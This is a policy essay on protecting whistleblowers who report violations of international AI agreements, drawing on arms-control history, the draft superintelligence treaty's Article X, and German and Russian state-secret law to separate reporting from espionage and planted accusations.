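# Telling treaty whistleblowers from spies and planted accusations

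## Treaty whistleblowing, espionage and the three fears about a reporting channel

A treaty whistleblower is a person who reports a suspected violation of an international agreement, usually by their own state or employer, to a body entitled to act on it. That body is often an inspectorate, an international organisation that checks whether the parties keep the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical weapons. Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would give individuals a protected way to send such reports. Governments have reasons to dislike the idea, because a report about a secret site can look much like spying, and the person who sends it may be mistaken or lying.

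### What insiders see that satellites miss

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Some verification is unilateral, meaning that a state watches others without needing permission, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms control treaties call national technical means. The rest is cooperative, meaning that the inspected state opens its sites, answers questions and tries to show that it is complying. Cooperation is risky because information that convinces an inspector may also help an enemy. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

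Unilateral methods work best on facilities that are large and give off a lot of heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that satellites can detect the cooling equipment and waste heat of a big data centre. A state could try to avoid detection by building underground and releasing the heat into a large body of water. Even a perfect image of the building would not show what the chips inside were computing.

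The violation may also be small. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and fit into two servers, which satellites will not find in a back room.

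Inspectors on the ground could find a violation, but only if they know which room to search. An insider can supply the suspicion needed to start a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site where a violation is suspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who would know about an undeclared AI data centre. They include the researchers, the officials who gave the order, construction and maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and electricity, and staff in finance, procurement and legal departments. The paper also counts the contributors named in the technical papers for three large models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams, though somebody would still have to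 build and run the site.

Past cases in other industries suggest that most whistleblowers are insiders. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90 percent worked for the organisation they reported. The lists lean towards famous American cases. They also leave out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so the figure does not show how likely a given insider is to come forward.

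Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge these programmes and staff interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, from development practices to chip production. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right, because a state that expects whistleblowers will use few people and watch them closely. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade the method. No such programme has yet been tested against a government determined to hide an AI project.

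### From "inspection by the people" to the AI proposals

The idea is much older than the worry about AI. In the late 1950s two writers on disarmament, Melman and Bohn, independently proposed that ordinary people report arms control violations by their governments and neighbours to an international authority. The proposal became known as inspection by the people. Portnoy (1971) took it up again in *Arms Control Procedure*, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored it for years.

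Portnoy's case for reviving it started from the four stages of a weapon's life: research and development, testing, production and deployment. Instruments detect tests and deployments well. Inspectors could not feasibly cover every building that might hold a laboratory or a factory, but both need many skilled people, who can talk. The example at the time was MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads, each with its own target. A satellite photograph cannot show whether a missile has one warhead or several, and an inspector would have to stand within a few feet of it to tell.

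Portnoy argued that four conditions must hold for the scheme to work. Enough people must be willing to report. They must have a secure way to reach the authority. They must be likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one. The authority must be able to find out whether a report is true.

Earlier writers had focused mostly on the second condition. Bohn wanted telephone offices throughout the participating countries, so that people could call anonymously even if the state tapped the lines. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed offices where a reporter could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, called for a free radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the authority's wavelength. Portnoy preferred the post. The authority could mail test letters to itself from all over a country and treat any that went missing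 as evidence of a violation.

Willingness to report looked harder to secure. Portnoy doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or protect a right to emigrate, against the will of a hostile government. A law that made it a crime not to report would probably fail too, since people who face contradictory orders tend to do nothing. The best hope was that citizens would see the treaty as good for their country and for themselves, and a 1958 opinion survey gave some support for that hope.

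Whether the third condition holds depends on the treaty. Neither superpower could have added enough missiles to an arsenal of over a thousand to tip the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But a small group with three or four bombs in suitcases might be enough to defeat a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons altogether. Similarly, if a few servers or a handful of researchers can break an AI agreement in a way that matters, very few people could report it. Even when many people work on a violation, they may not recognize it, because a worker who makes one part of a machine may have no idea what the machine is for. Portnoy wanted the authority to advertise in technical journals the processes, machines and specifications that ought to arouse suspicion.

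For the fourth condition, Portnoy looked to the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications from individuals since 1953 and had rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment. An arms control authority might screen reports in a similar way, but Portnoy's suggestion of forwarding reports about one country to its adversary caused trouble. Under the proposal, the adversary could compare the reports with its own intelligence and decide whether to pursue them.

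Portnoy's article already contains all the main objections to today's AI proposals. Forwarding the reports might disclose legitimate military secrets to the adversary. Critics said no major power would let its citizens "determine by themselves when disloyalty is required". False reports might also flood the authority, some from honest people who were wrong and some from violators who wanted to dull its alertness. Portnoy proposed starting small, using popular reporting to supplement other methods, and relying on it more as confidence grew. Governments never tested this approach. Nikita Khrushchev had told a questioner in 1960 that the Soviet Union would sign such a proposal at any time, but no treaty resulted.

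In the 1990s the physicist Joseph Rotblat argued for a similar scheme under the name societal verification. Writers on AI governance later applied the idea to AI. Wasil and colleagues included whistleblowers among their ten verification methods and recommended payment for verified information, anonymous channels, legal support and protection across borders. They classed the method under national technical means, alongside satellites and financial intelligence, because a government can use it without the suspected state's consent. That classification makes practical sense, but it supports much of the sceptics' case, because it makes a whistleblower one more instrument with which one state watches another.

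Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Among those that rely on people, they separate whistleblower programmes from national intelligence activities. In their account, the inspected state agrees to a whistleblower programme in advance. The programme could require the state to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors secure, with every visit the same length so that those who report something don't stand out. During the visits, employees could check the state's declarations about their own work and say if something was wrong.

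The same agreement would limit what they may hand over. They could give a high-level description of the violation and the information needed to investigate it, but they could not share copies of models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. The parties would also agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that an employee could tell the employer if an inspector was seeking trade secrets. Baker and colleagues contrast this with espionage, since a state may regard such a programme as legitimate and help it to run, which no state does for a rival's spies.

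### Whom Article X would protect

Article X of the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues is the fullest legal text for an AI reporting channel. They noticed that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant whose own government decided to retaliate, and they wrote Article X to try to close that gap for AI.

It covers anyone with material information, including employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers. It also covers family members and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. To qualify, a person must act in good faith and give credible information to the treaty's own bodies or to a member state. The information must concern an actual, attempted or planned violation, or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. The examples Scher and colleagues give are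 concealed chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations.

States would have to protect these people from dismissal, blacklisting, harassment, prosecution, imprisonment and violence, and non-disclosure agreements could not be enforced against a protected report. The treaty's technical body would run secure channels that whistleblowers could use anonymously. Member states would offer asylum and safe-conduct papers to whistleblowers and their families, much as Szilard had wanted. Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing a protected identity without authorization, would violate the treaty.

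The article does not draw a line between whistleblowing and espionage. Its only tests for a reporter are good faith and credibility. It does not limit surplus information, meaning secrets in a report that are not needed to show the violation, although the body that receives reports must guard the secrets it learns. It also does not exclude a person who collected the evidence because an intelligence service asked for it. Scher and colleagues did, however, leave rewards out of the text, and remarked that payment "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

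The precedents cited for asylum show how close treaty whistleblowing is to espionage. One is a 1949 American law that let up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, settle in the United States if that served national security or the work of its intelligence services. A government that already suspects the reporting channel of recruiting spies would see this precedent as confirmation. It would see further confirmation in the article's fourth paragraph, under which the technical body gives the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The version published as *Article X* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks that paragraph and sets a different voting rule for inspections, but its whistleblower clauses are nearly identical.

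As of December 2026, no AI agreement with a channel of this kind appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has no inspectorate and relies on national oversight bodies and on governments' reports to a conference of the parties. In the European Union, as Scher and colleagues note, existing whistleblower law extends to people who report breaches of the AI Act. This protects people who report on companies and others bound by EU law, but a citizen who wants to tell an international inspectorate that their government is cheating on an arms limit would need different protection.

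The United States and China have only talked so far, though more than they had a year ago. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November. These are channels between governments and have no role for individuals. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes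 Chinese and Western researchers, concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical and mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and talks with the authorities.

### Whistleblowers, leakers, spies and traitors

Six words come up whenever someone takes a secret out of a government building. More than one can apply to the same act, because each depends on a different aspect of it, but people often use them as if they were mutually exclusive.

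Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by a present or former member of an organisation to someone who may be able to stop it. Leaking is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, most often to the press, whether or not it exposes wrongdoing. Espionage, in ordinary usage, means obtaining or passing on secret information for the benefit of a foreign power. Treason is a betrayal of the allegiance owed to a state. The United States Constitution confines it to making war on the country or siding with its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. Defection is abandoning one's own state for a rival, with or without secrets to offer. Disinformation is false information spread to deceive. When someone passes on false information believing it is true, writers on the subject usually call that misinformation.

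A scientist who flees abroad and shows a foreign government proof of an illegal weapons programme could fit all of the first five descriptions at once, depending on who is describing the act and which law they apply.

International law defines spies only for wartime. Under Article 29 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a person is a spy only if he obtains or tries to obtain information in a belligerent's zone of operations, acts clandestinely or on false pretences, and intends to communicate the information to the hostile party. Soldiers who scout behind enemy lines without a disguise are not spies. Article 46 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, likewise does not count members of the armed forces as spies if they gather information in uniform. Members of the armed forces who are caught spying have no right to prisoner-of-war status.

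An engineer who reports a data centre in peacetime falls well outside this definition. There is no belligerent, zone of operations or hostile party, and someone who learned of the site through an ordinary job did not get in under false pretences. But no treaty defines peacetime espionage, so each state defines it in its own criminal law, and these laws differ on which secrets and recipients count and what state of mind is required. The same report could be lawful in one member state and bring a long prison sentence in another.

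Anyone drafting a rule to separate reporting from spying therefore has to choose which of five features it should depend on: the content of the report, its recipient, whether anyone directed or paid for the collection, what the reporter believed, and what the reporter meant to achieve.

### Three fears that call for different remedies

Governments have at least three separate fears about a reporting channel, which they tend to voice as a single worry about security. A safeguard against one may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

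One fear is that secrets will leak through the channel. A reporter may include more than is needed to show the violation, or the inspectorate may pass on what it receives, either deliberately or because a foreign service has an agent on its staff. Even a state that keeps every rule can lose secrets this way, since a report about a suspicious but lawful military site still describes the site.

Many governments would object to a report as disloyal even if it were true, contained nothing superfluous and never leaked, because a citizen had bypassed them and gone to outsiders. Tighter handling of documents would not address this objection, which is about who gets to decide.

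The last fear is of planted reports, which are false or doctored accusations that someone deliberately puts into the channel, either directly or through a person who believes them. The accused state, though innocent, must then either open a site it would rather keep closed or refuse and look guilty, and a rival may have wanted to force that choice.

A government that is cheating also fears true reports, and it can present that fear as any of the other three. This is a reason to examine each objection closely before accepting it, but not to dismiss it, since honest governments raise the same objections.

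Remedies for one problem can worsen another. Stripping a report to its bare evidence protects secrets, but it leaves inspectors with less to check, which helps a forger. Money attracts reporters, but it also makes them look like hired agents and gives liars a motive. Baker and colleagues would weaken that motive by paying only when other evidence confirms the report, but reporters would still look like hired agents. Heavy penalties for false reports would deter some liars, but they would also frighten people who are telling the truth and cannot prove it. This would add to the chilling effect, the loss of honest reports through fear of punishment, exposure or disbelief.

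### One engineer, five reports

A hypothetical engineer works at a data centre full of AI chips that her government has not declared, in breach of a treaty. She sends a file to the treaty's inspectorate. The file could have any of five histories.

1. It contains only the evidence needed to show the violation: the location, delivery records for the chips and a few electricity bills.
2. It contains the same evidence plus designs for a new chip, which have nothing to do with the violation.
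3. It contains exactly what the first file does, but she gathered the material at the request and expense of a rival state's intelligence service.
4. The documents are forgeries. Somebody passed them to her, and she believes them.
5. The documents are forgeries and she knows it.

In the last two versions there is no undeclared data centre, and she works at a lawful one. She acts on someone else's instructions only in version 3.

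Most people would want to protect her in version 1 and not in version 5. Versions 2 to 4 are harder. In version 2, a government could fairly object only to the chip designs. In version 3, she has worked for a foreign service, but the inspectorate has the same true evidence of the same violation. In version 4, the accusation is worthless, but she has done nothing dishonest.

None of the five features is enough on its own to sort these cases. The recipient is always the inspectorate, so a rule that protected every report to it would also protect the spy and the liar. A rule about content can identify the chip designs and, once someone has checked the documents, the forgeries, but it cannot separate version 1 from version 3, where the pages are the same, or version 4 from version 5. Direction and payment identify only version 3. Belief identifies version 5 but does not separate the engineer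 who works for a rival service from the one who acted alone.

Purpose is an unreliable test, though it looks more promising because the law often depends on what a person meant to do. An engineer recruited by a foreign service may sincerely want to stop a dangerous project. Whoever added the chip designs may have been malicious, or may just have copied a whole folder in a hurry.

Combining features does better. The table sets out four facts about each version, two about content, one about direction and one about belief.

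| Version | Are the documents genuine? | Is there surplus information? | Did a rival ask and pay for it? | Does she believe the documents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the evidence needed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Evidence plus chip designs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Evidence gathered for a rival service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Forgeries she believes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Forgeries she knows about | No | No | No | No |

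No two rows match, so the four facts together distinguish all five versions, and all four are needed. Version 1 would have the same row as version 4 without the first column, as version 2 without the second, and as version 3 without the third. Without the last column, the deceived engineer and the liar would have the same row.

An inspectorate official who opens the file does not have this table. The official can see any chip designs in the file, but not whether the source was paid, what the source believes or where the documents came from. If the forger did good work, four of the five files could be identical, including the electricity bills.

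## Can a treaty violation be a state secret?

The contents of the engineer's file are the only thing an official can study without knowing anything about her. Under a simple test based on those contents alone, she would not be a spy if the fact she disclosed is itself a breach of the treaty, because her state had no right to hide it. Such a fact is an illegal secret, meaning a fact that a state hides and that is itself a serious breach of law or of an arms limitation treaty.

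Germany has answered this question both ways. In 1931 its supreme court sentenced two men to prison for revealing an air force that a peace treaty had forbidden. In 1968 its parliament decided that a hidden breach of an arms treaty is not a state secret, but it added exceptions that considerably narrow this rule.

### The hidden air force

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. The German armed forces, known as the Reichswehr, evaded both restrictions. On 12 March 1929 the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne* printed an article by the journalist Walter Kreiser about how they evaded the air force ban. Germany's Federal Court of Justice summarised the article in BGH (1992).

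According to Kreiser, a coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised branch of the naval command. Its counterpart on land was "Department M" at a Berlin airfield. The defence ministry did not want to explain to an inquisitive member of parliament that "military" also begins with M, so it moved the department to the other side of the airfield and renamed it after the aircraft maker Albatros. Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, some of which were at times abroad.

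On 23 November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then the supreme court, convicted Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and sentenced each to eighteen months in prison. A military expert had testified under oath that both departments were disguised military units, and the judges did not treat the article as false. They counted five details as secrets: the move, the new name, the comparison with the naval unit, the number of aircraft and the use of some of them abroad. They reasoned that foreign intelligence services might send agents to follow up these details and that foreign armies might plan around them.

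The judges also feared that an accusation of breaking the treaty would cause Germany trouble abroad. This part of their reasoning is a problem for anyone designing a reporting channel, because it makes the violation itself a ground for secrecy. A more serious breach will cause more trouble if it is discovered, so by this reasoning there is a stronger case for hiding it.

The court rejected any right to denounce breaches of international law in public. It held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could press for obedience to the law only through its authorities. Whether citizens owe such loyalty is a moral question, but the court also had a legal reason for disregarding the treaty. *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) describes an earlier case in which the same court held that Versailles bound states and not their citizens. On that view,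 a breach of the treaty did not change what citizens had to keep secret under German criminal law.

By convicting the two men of betraying a secret, the court in effect publicly confirmed that the secret was true. The *New York Evening Post* pointed this out at the time, ahead of the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva. The German Foreign Office tried to limit the damage by wrongly claiming that the court had convicted the men only of attempted treason.

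### Eleven convictions and many doubtful reports

Such prosecutions were rarer than the trial's fame suggests. Tscheu cites an earlier count of only eleven cases in which the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason during the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. Most involved journalists with communist ties. Investigations were far more common because prosecutors had to open one whenever somebody filed a complaint.

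For most of the 1920s, prosecutors delayed or dropped cases at the request of the Foreign Office, which did much to keep trials rare. The office also supplied experts to the court. In 1925 the ministries suspended all pending cases while Germany negotiated the Locarno treaties, which were part of its reconciliation with France. The diplomats disliked the articles, but they thought trials would do more harm by suggesting that Germany had something to hide. Their intervention protected journalists only while it suited foreign policy. After the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, died in 1929, the office lost influence and could delay the Weltbühne trial but not prevent it.

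The law gave journalists little to rely on. The main treason clause punished the publication of news that had to stay secret from other governments for "the good of the Reich". The Reichsgericht had ruled in 1884 that this phrase had no fixed legal meaning and depended on the political situation, which the government of the day assessed in practice. A report's content therefore mattered a great deal, but the government it accused had most of the say in judging whether that content had to stay secret.

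In 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, proposed a narrower reading. He argued that Germany's real interest lay in carrying out the treaty, so revealing a forbidden arms depot was a crime only if the report implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the depot. This reading is backwards for a treaty channel, because it would protect people who report a disobedient officer but punish people who report the government.

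The court did not accept even that much in 1923, after French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region in western Germany. It convicted the journalist Walter Oehme, reasoning that a government too weak to stop illegal forces would also alarm foreign powers.

Tscheu also found that officials in the Foreign Office and the Reichswehr ministry considered most of the pacifists' reports partly inaccurate, exaggerated or invented. These officials were not neutral, since the Reichswehr was running the illegal programmes. In Oehme's case the court declared all his reports untrue, apparently because the ministries' experts said so. Yet he had written about secret talks on a border defence force, and in January 1923 two ministers did make a secret agreement about border units.

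The evidence against Berthold Jacob is stronger. In 1925 he claimed that many of the soldiers who had drowned in a ferry accident were illegally recruited temporary volunteers. He relied mainly on hearsay, and most newspapers that supported the republic also thought the claim unfounded. The ministries' low opinion of the other reports deserves somewhat less weight, but an inspectorate could not safely assume that people who accuse their government of cheating are usually right.

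The court convicted Jacob and his editor of treason under Weimar law in 1928, even though it found their information false. It reasoned that a false report could also give the former enemies material for an accusation.

### The 1992 refusal to reopen the case

Ossietzky later received the Nobel Peace Prize. He died in May 1938 from the effects of his detention by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. His daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. She argued that the French army had already known what the article disclosed, and she named two historians as experts. She also argued that the treaty had been part of German law, and that regulations of 1926 had made it a crime to build military aircraft, the activity Ossietzky had exposed. The maximum sentence under those regulations was three months in prison, a sixth of the sentence he received.

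The BGH turned her down on procedural grounds. German courts can reopen a final judgment because of new facts, new evidence or a dishonest judge, but not merely because the original judges misunderstood the law, however badly. The BGH therefore declined to examine the old doctrine of treason by publication.

The judges required that foreign governments had known the exact details on which the conviction rested, not just that Germany was rearming. The only relevant French intelligence report from that time that the historians could cite was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article appeared, and the French military archive refused access to the files. The decision does not settle whether the 1931 court was right to treat a treaty violation as a state secret.

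### What the 1968 reform changed

Parliament had answered that question for future cases 24 years earlier. Under § 93(1) of the German Criminal Code, a state secret is a fact, object or piece of knowledge that only a limited group can access and that must be kept from a foreign power to avert the danger of serious harm to Germany's external security. A document stamped secret is not necessarily a state secret, because judges can check whether the need for secrecy is real.

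Under § 93(2), a fact that meets that definition is still not a state secret if it violates the free democratic basic order, meaning the core principles of a constitutional democracy. The same applies if it violates arms limitations agreed between states and Germany is hiding the breach from its treaty partners. In *Die Staatsschutzdelikte im Lichte des Medienstrafrechts*, a survey of how these offences apply to the media, Heinrich (2017) stresses that no other kind of illegality has this effect, so a secret programme that broke only an environmental law would remain a state secret.

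The legislators chose this short list over a broader test. A rival draft by a group of legal scholars would have punished a disclosure only if it did the country more harm than good. The parliamentary committee behind the 1968 reform rejected that test in its written report (Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues, in *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform*). It argued that judges would have had to weigh the political consequences of a leak, which no court can reliably establish, and that prosecutors could rarely have proved that a defendant intended the overall harm. Both objections are good, and there is a further problem, which is that under a balancing test someone considering a disclosure could not know beforehand whether it would be a crime.

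The committee also acted against the mosaic theory, under which courts had sometimes treated a collection of public facts as a state secret if together they formed a new picture. The reformers wanted to end this because it threatened ordinary journalism. Heinrich thinks the theory survives only in narrow cases where only specialists could have drawn the conclusion. That could still affect an analyst who locates an undeclared data centre from planning files and electricity records.

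The rule on arms treaties also has a gap. According to Arndt and colleagues, a breach does not count as illegal for this purpose if the treaty partners know about it. Arndt and colleagues were thinking of old restrictions that had fallen out of use without being formally repealed.

That purpose is sensible, but the effect could be perverse. One of the historians in the Ossietzky case concluded that the Allies already knew of serious German violations in March 1929. Proof that they knew the details would have helped Ossietzky's defence by showing that the article revealed no secret. Under the modern rule, the same proof could help the prosecution, because a breach known to the treaty partners can become a protected secret again. As Heinrich explains, a fact does not generally stop being a state secret just because one foreign power has learned it.

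### The public may know, a foreign power may not

Under § 97a, anyone who passes an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary commits a crime equivalent to treason if this creates a danger of serious harm to Germany's external security. Publishing the same secret is not treason, whatever the publisher's motive. Kreiser could print his article today without risking a treason charge, at least if Germany had hidden the breach from its partners, but he could go to prison for mailing the same pages to a foreign embassy. In especially serious cases, treason is punishable by five years to life in prison, according to *Der strafrechtliche Schutz von Geheimnissen* (2010), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

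This difference exists because citizens who learn of an illegal programme can debate it and force the government to stop, and that benefit justifies some risk to security. A secret message to a foreign government gives the public nothing to debate. Heinrich adds that the reporter's own government will go on believing the matter is secret, so it cannot prepare for the consequences.

The argument is convincing for a letter to a rival's embassy but much weaker for a report to an inspectorate. An inspectorate exists to get violations corrected, and it would normally confront the accused state with its findings. Publication informs every foreign power at once. Yet someone who strictly follows the German rule when reporting a violation is safer going to a newspaper than to a confidential body that might have kept the military details from everyone else. A treaty channel should encourage people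 to go to the confidential body instead.

The requirement of serious harm does not solve the problem either. Heinrich notes that the danger may come from the illegality of the secret itself. If the discovery of a hidden arsenal could lead to sanctions or the loss of Germany's allies, that might be enough for a conviction. The 1931 court's reasoning would then apply again, since the most serious violations would be the most dangerous to reveal. The reporter has some protection if the recipient is a friendly power or already has full and certain knowledge of the secret, because the disclosure may then create no danger.

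### When the reporter is wrong about the law

A reporter who reveals a programme she wrongly believes to be illegal has disclosed a real state secret. Under § 97b she escapes punishment only if she was not to blame for the mistake, she was trying to counter the supposed violation, and the disclosure was an appropriate means of doing so. To meet the last condition, she must normally have asked a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, for help beforehand. Officials and soldiers must also have gone to a superior.

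Arndt and colleagues justified this strictness by the damage a disclosure can do, since nobody can take back a genuine secret once it is out. They therefore expected the reporter to make enquiries, examine her suspicion thoroughly and choose the route that does the least harm. A court should weigh the seriousness of the violation she suspected against the danger she created.

Critics accept that such mistakes are dangerous but object to how the rule treats the people who make them. Criminal law normally punishes people only for what they can be blamed for. Under § 97b, however, a court can convict someone whose mistake was unavoidable, simply because she used the wrong means, and can convict someone who was merely careless as if she had revealed a lawful secret on purpose. Someone who instead wrongly thought that a fact did not need to be secret at all can rely on the ordinary rules, which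 are more lenient. Heinrich thinks these results violate the constitutional principles of guilt and equality, and suggests that judges interpret the section narrowly or at least reduce the sentence.

The duty to ask a member of parliament creates another legal risk for the reporter. Arndt and colleagues assumed that members could lawfully receive such information, but according to Heinrich, the prevailing view among legal commentators is that members have no general authority to receive state secrets. If that view is correct, the reporter may commit an offence by taking the step that was supposed to protect her.

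The two sections could also treat a mistaken reporter better than a correct one, which the rules should not do. Read literally, § 97b could excuse a person who told a foreign power about a lawful programme and honestly believed it illegal, while a person who was right about the illegality would face § 97a, which has no such excuse. Some commentators would apply § 97a to both. The case may never arise, because a court would seldom accept a secret message to a foreign power as an appropriate means.

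### Would an inspectorate count as a foreign power?

The engineer's position under § 97a depends on whether the inspectorate is a "foreign power" or an intermediary of one. Arndt and colleagues do not define "foreign power" in their explanation of the treason provisions. Their examples are a foreign power's organs, its highest government offices and its secret service, so they were evidently thinking of states. An international inspectorate belongs to no single state, and the accused country may well be one of its members.

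The word "intermediary" makes the answer less reassuring. Heinrich describes intermediaries as people who are likely to pass the secret on because they serve a foreign power or act on its commission. An inspector on loan from a rival's defence ministry might fit that description. So might the technical body in the draft superintelligence treaty, which would have to forward everything it receives to the United States and China. Arndt and colleagues also thought that a traitor could use an innocent messenger. A person who sent a file to an inspectorate to get it to a rival could therefore not rely on the inspectorate's good reputation.

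These materials do not settle whether the inspectorate is a foreign power or an intermediary. If it is neither, § 97a does not apply to a report that contains only an illegal secret, because the section covers no other recipients. If it is one or the other, the same report may be equivalent to treason. Even if § 97a does not apply, officials and soldiers could still be liable, because German law has a separate offence for those who breach official secrecy.

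### What decided the Nikitin and Mirzayanov cases

Two Russian prosecutions from the 1990s left it unclear whether a government can keep its own wrongdoing secret, though both look like natural tests of that question.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. In 1992, while governments were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention, he told the press that the institute had secretly created a new kind of nerve agent. He described the programme without publishing the formulas. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and tried him in closed court in early 1994. The defence objected that the lists of what counted as secret were themselves secret. In March 1994, after protests by scientists and human rights groups abroad, prosecutors dropped the case on the ground that he had committed no crime, so no court ruled on whether such a programme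 could be a state secret.

Aleksandr Nikitin was a retired naval officer who had inspected the safety of military nuclear reactors. He helped Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, write a report on radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him in February 1996, and prosecutors charged him with treason through espionage. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2000. The prosecution had relied on unpublished defence ministry orders, some issued after the acts in question. The Russian constitution bars the state from punishing people under secret or retroactive rules.

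Russian law did contain a content test. The 1993 law on state secrets forbids officials to classify information about the state of the environment or about unlawful acts by state bodies. As written, that is broader than the German list. But Nikitin was acquitted mainly because the secrecy rules were defective, and a government can fix that by publishing better rules. A rule limited to breaches of arms treaties would have helped Mirzayanov little, since no treaty in force in 1992 banned Russia from developing chemical weapons. The convention that banned their development took effect in 1997.

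The cases do support the more modest demand that a reporter be able to find out in advance which facts are secret. She cannot do that if she is not allowed to read the list of secret facts.

### Applying the test to the engineer's files

In version 1, the engineer sends only the evidence needed to show an undeclared data centre. This should be the easiest case, and it nearly is under a content test that covers the treaty. The difficulty is that the German rule exempts facts that violate an arms limitation. The existence of the data centre violates the treaty, but an electricity bill only helps to prove the violation. A strict judge could exempt the accusation and still treat the proof as secret, so the engineer could say what her government was doing but not show it. A workable rule would have to cover the evidence reasonably needed to establish the breach.

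The problem in version 2 is the surplus information. The treaty violation does not make the chip designs illegal, and they remain state secrets if their loss would seriously endanger the country. A content test therefore divides the file into a part she may send and a part she may not. That is sound in principle, but evidence rarely divides so neatly. For example, the 1931 court counted the number of aircraft as a secret in its own right, but without that number a reader could not have known whether the aircraft amounted to an air force or were just a few test planes.

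If the inspectorate is not a foreign power, including the designs could still be an offence, though a lesser one than treason. According to Arndt and colleagues, the lesser offence requires a danger that the unauthorised recipient will make the secret available to a foreign power. Her liability would then depend partly on how well the inspectorate guards its files, which she cannot judge.

In version 3, where the pages are the same as in version 1, she breaks German law in other ways, by telling a foreign power and by working for a foreign secret service, which is a separate offence.

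The forgeries in versions 4 and 5 reveal no violation, so a content test cannot protect either report as the disclosure of an illegal secret. Sending invented documents does not in itself disclose a state secret, though an engineer who knew they were false could face the separate German offence of treasonous forgery. If the file also contains something true, such as the layout of the lawful site where the engineer works, a deceived engineer would have to meet the conditions of § 97b for that part, and a court would ask whether she should have spotted the forgery.

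An engineer may face the same problem even when every document is genuine. She can count the chips in a hall, but she usually cannot see what her government has declared to the inspectorate. The site might be exempt, or the government might have told its treaty partners about it in confidence. Under § 93(2), telling them would be enough to make an illegal secret lawful, and perhaps only a few diplomats know whether that happened. The content test therefore makes her freedom depend on information that the state controls and has good reason to withhold from her.

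The adviser that German law provides, a member of parliament, may know no more than the engineer. The inspectorate is much better placed to check because it holds the declarations. It could let people ask whether a site is declared before they hand over any documents. This would need care, because a rival could use the service to find out which sites are undeclared.

### Would an AI agreement be an "arms limitation"?

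Arndt and colleagues tied the German rule to whatever limits Germany accepts in international treaties, and deliberately did not confine it to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A treaty banning certain autonomous weapons would very probably qualify, and so would a limit on AI systems that control nuclear forces.

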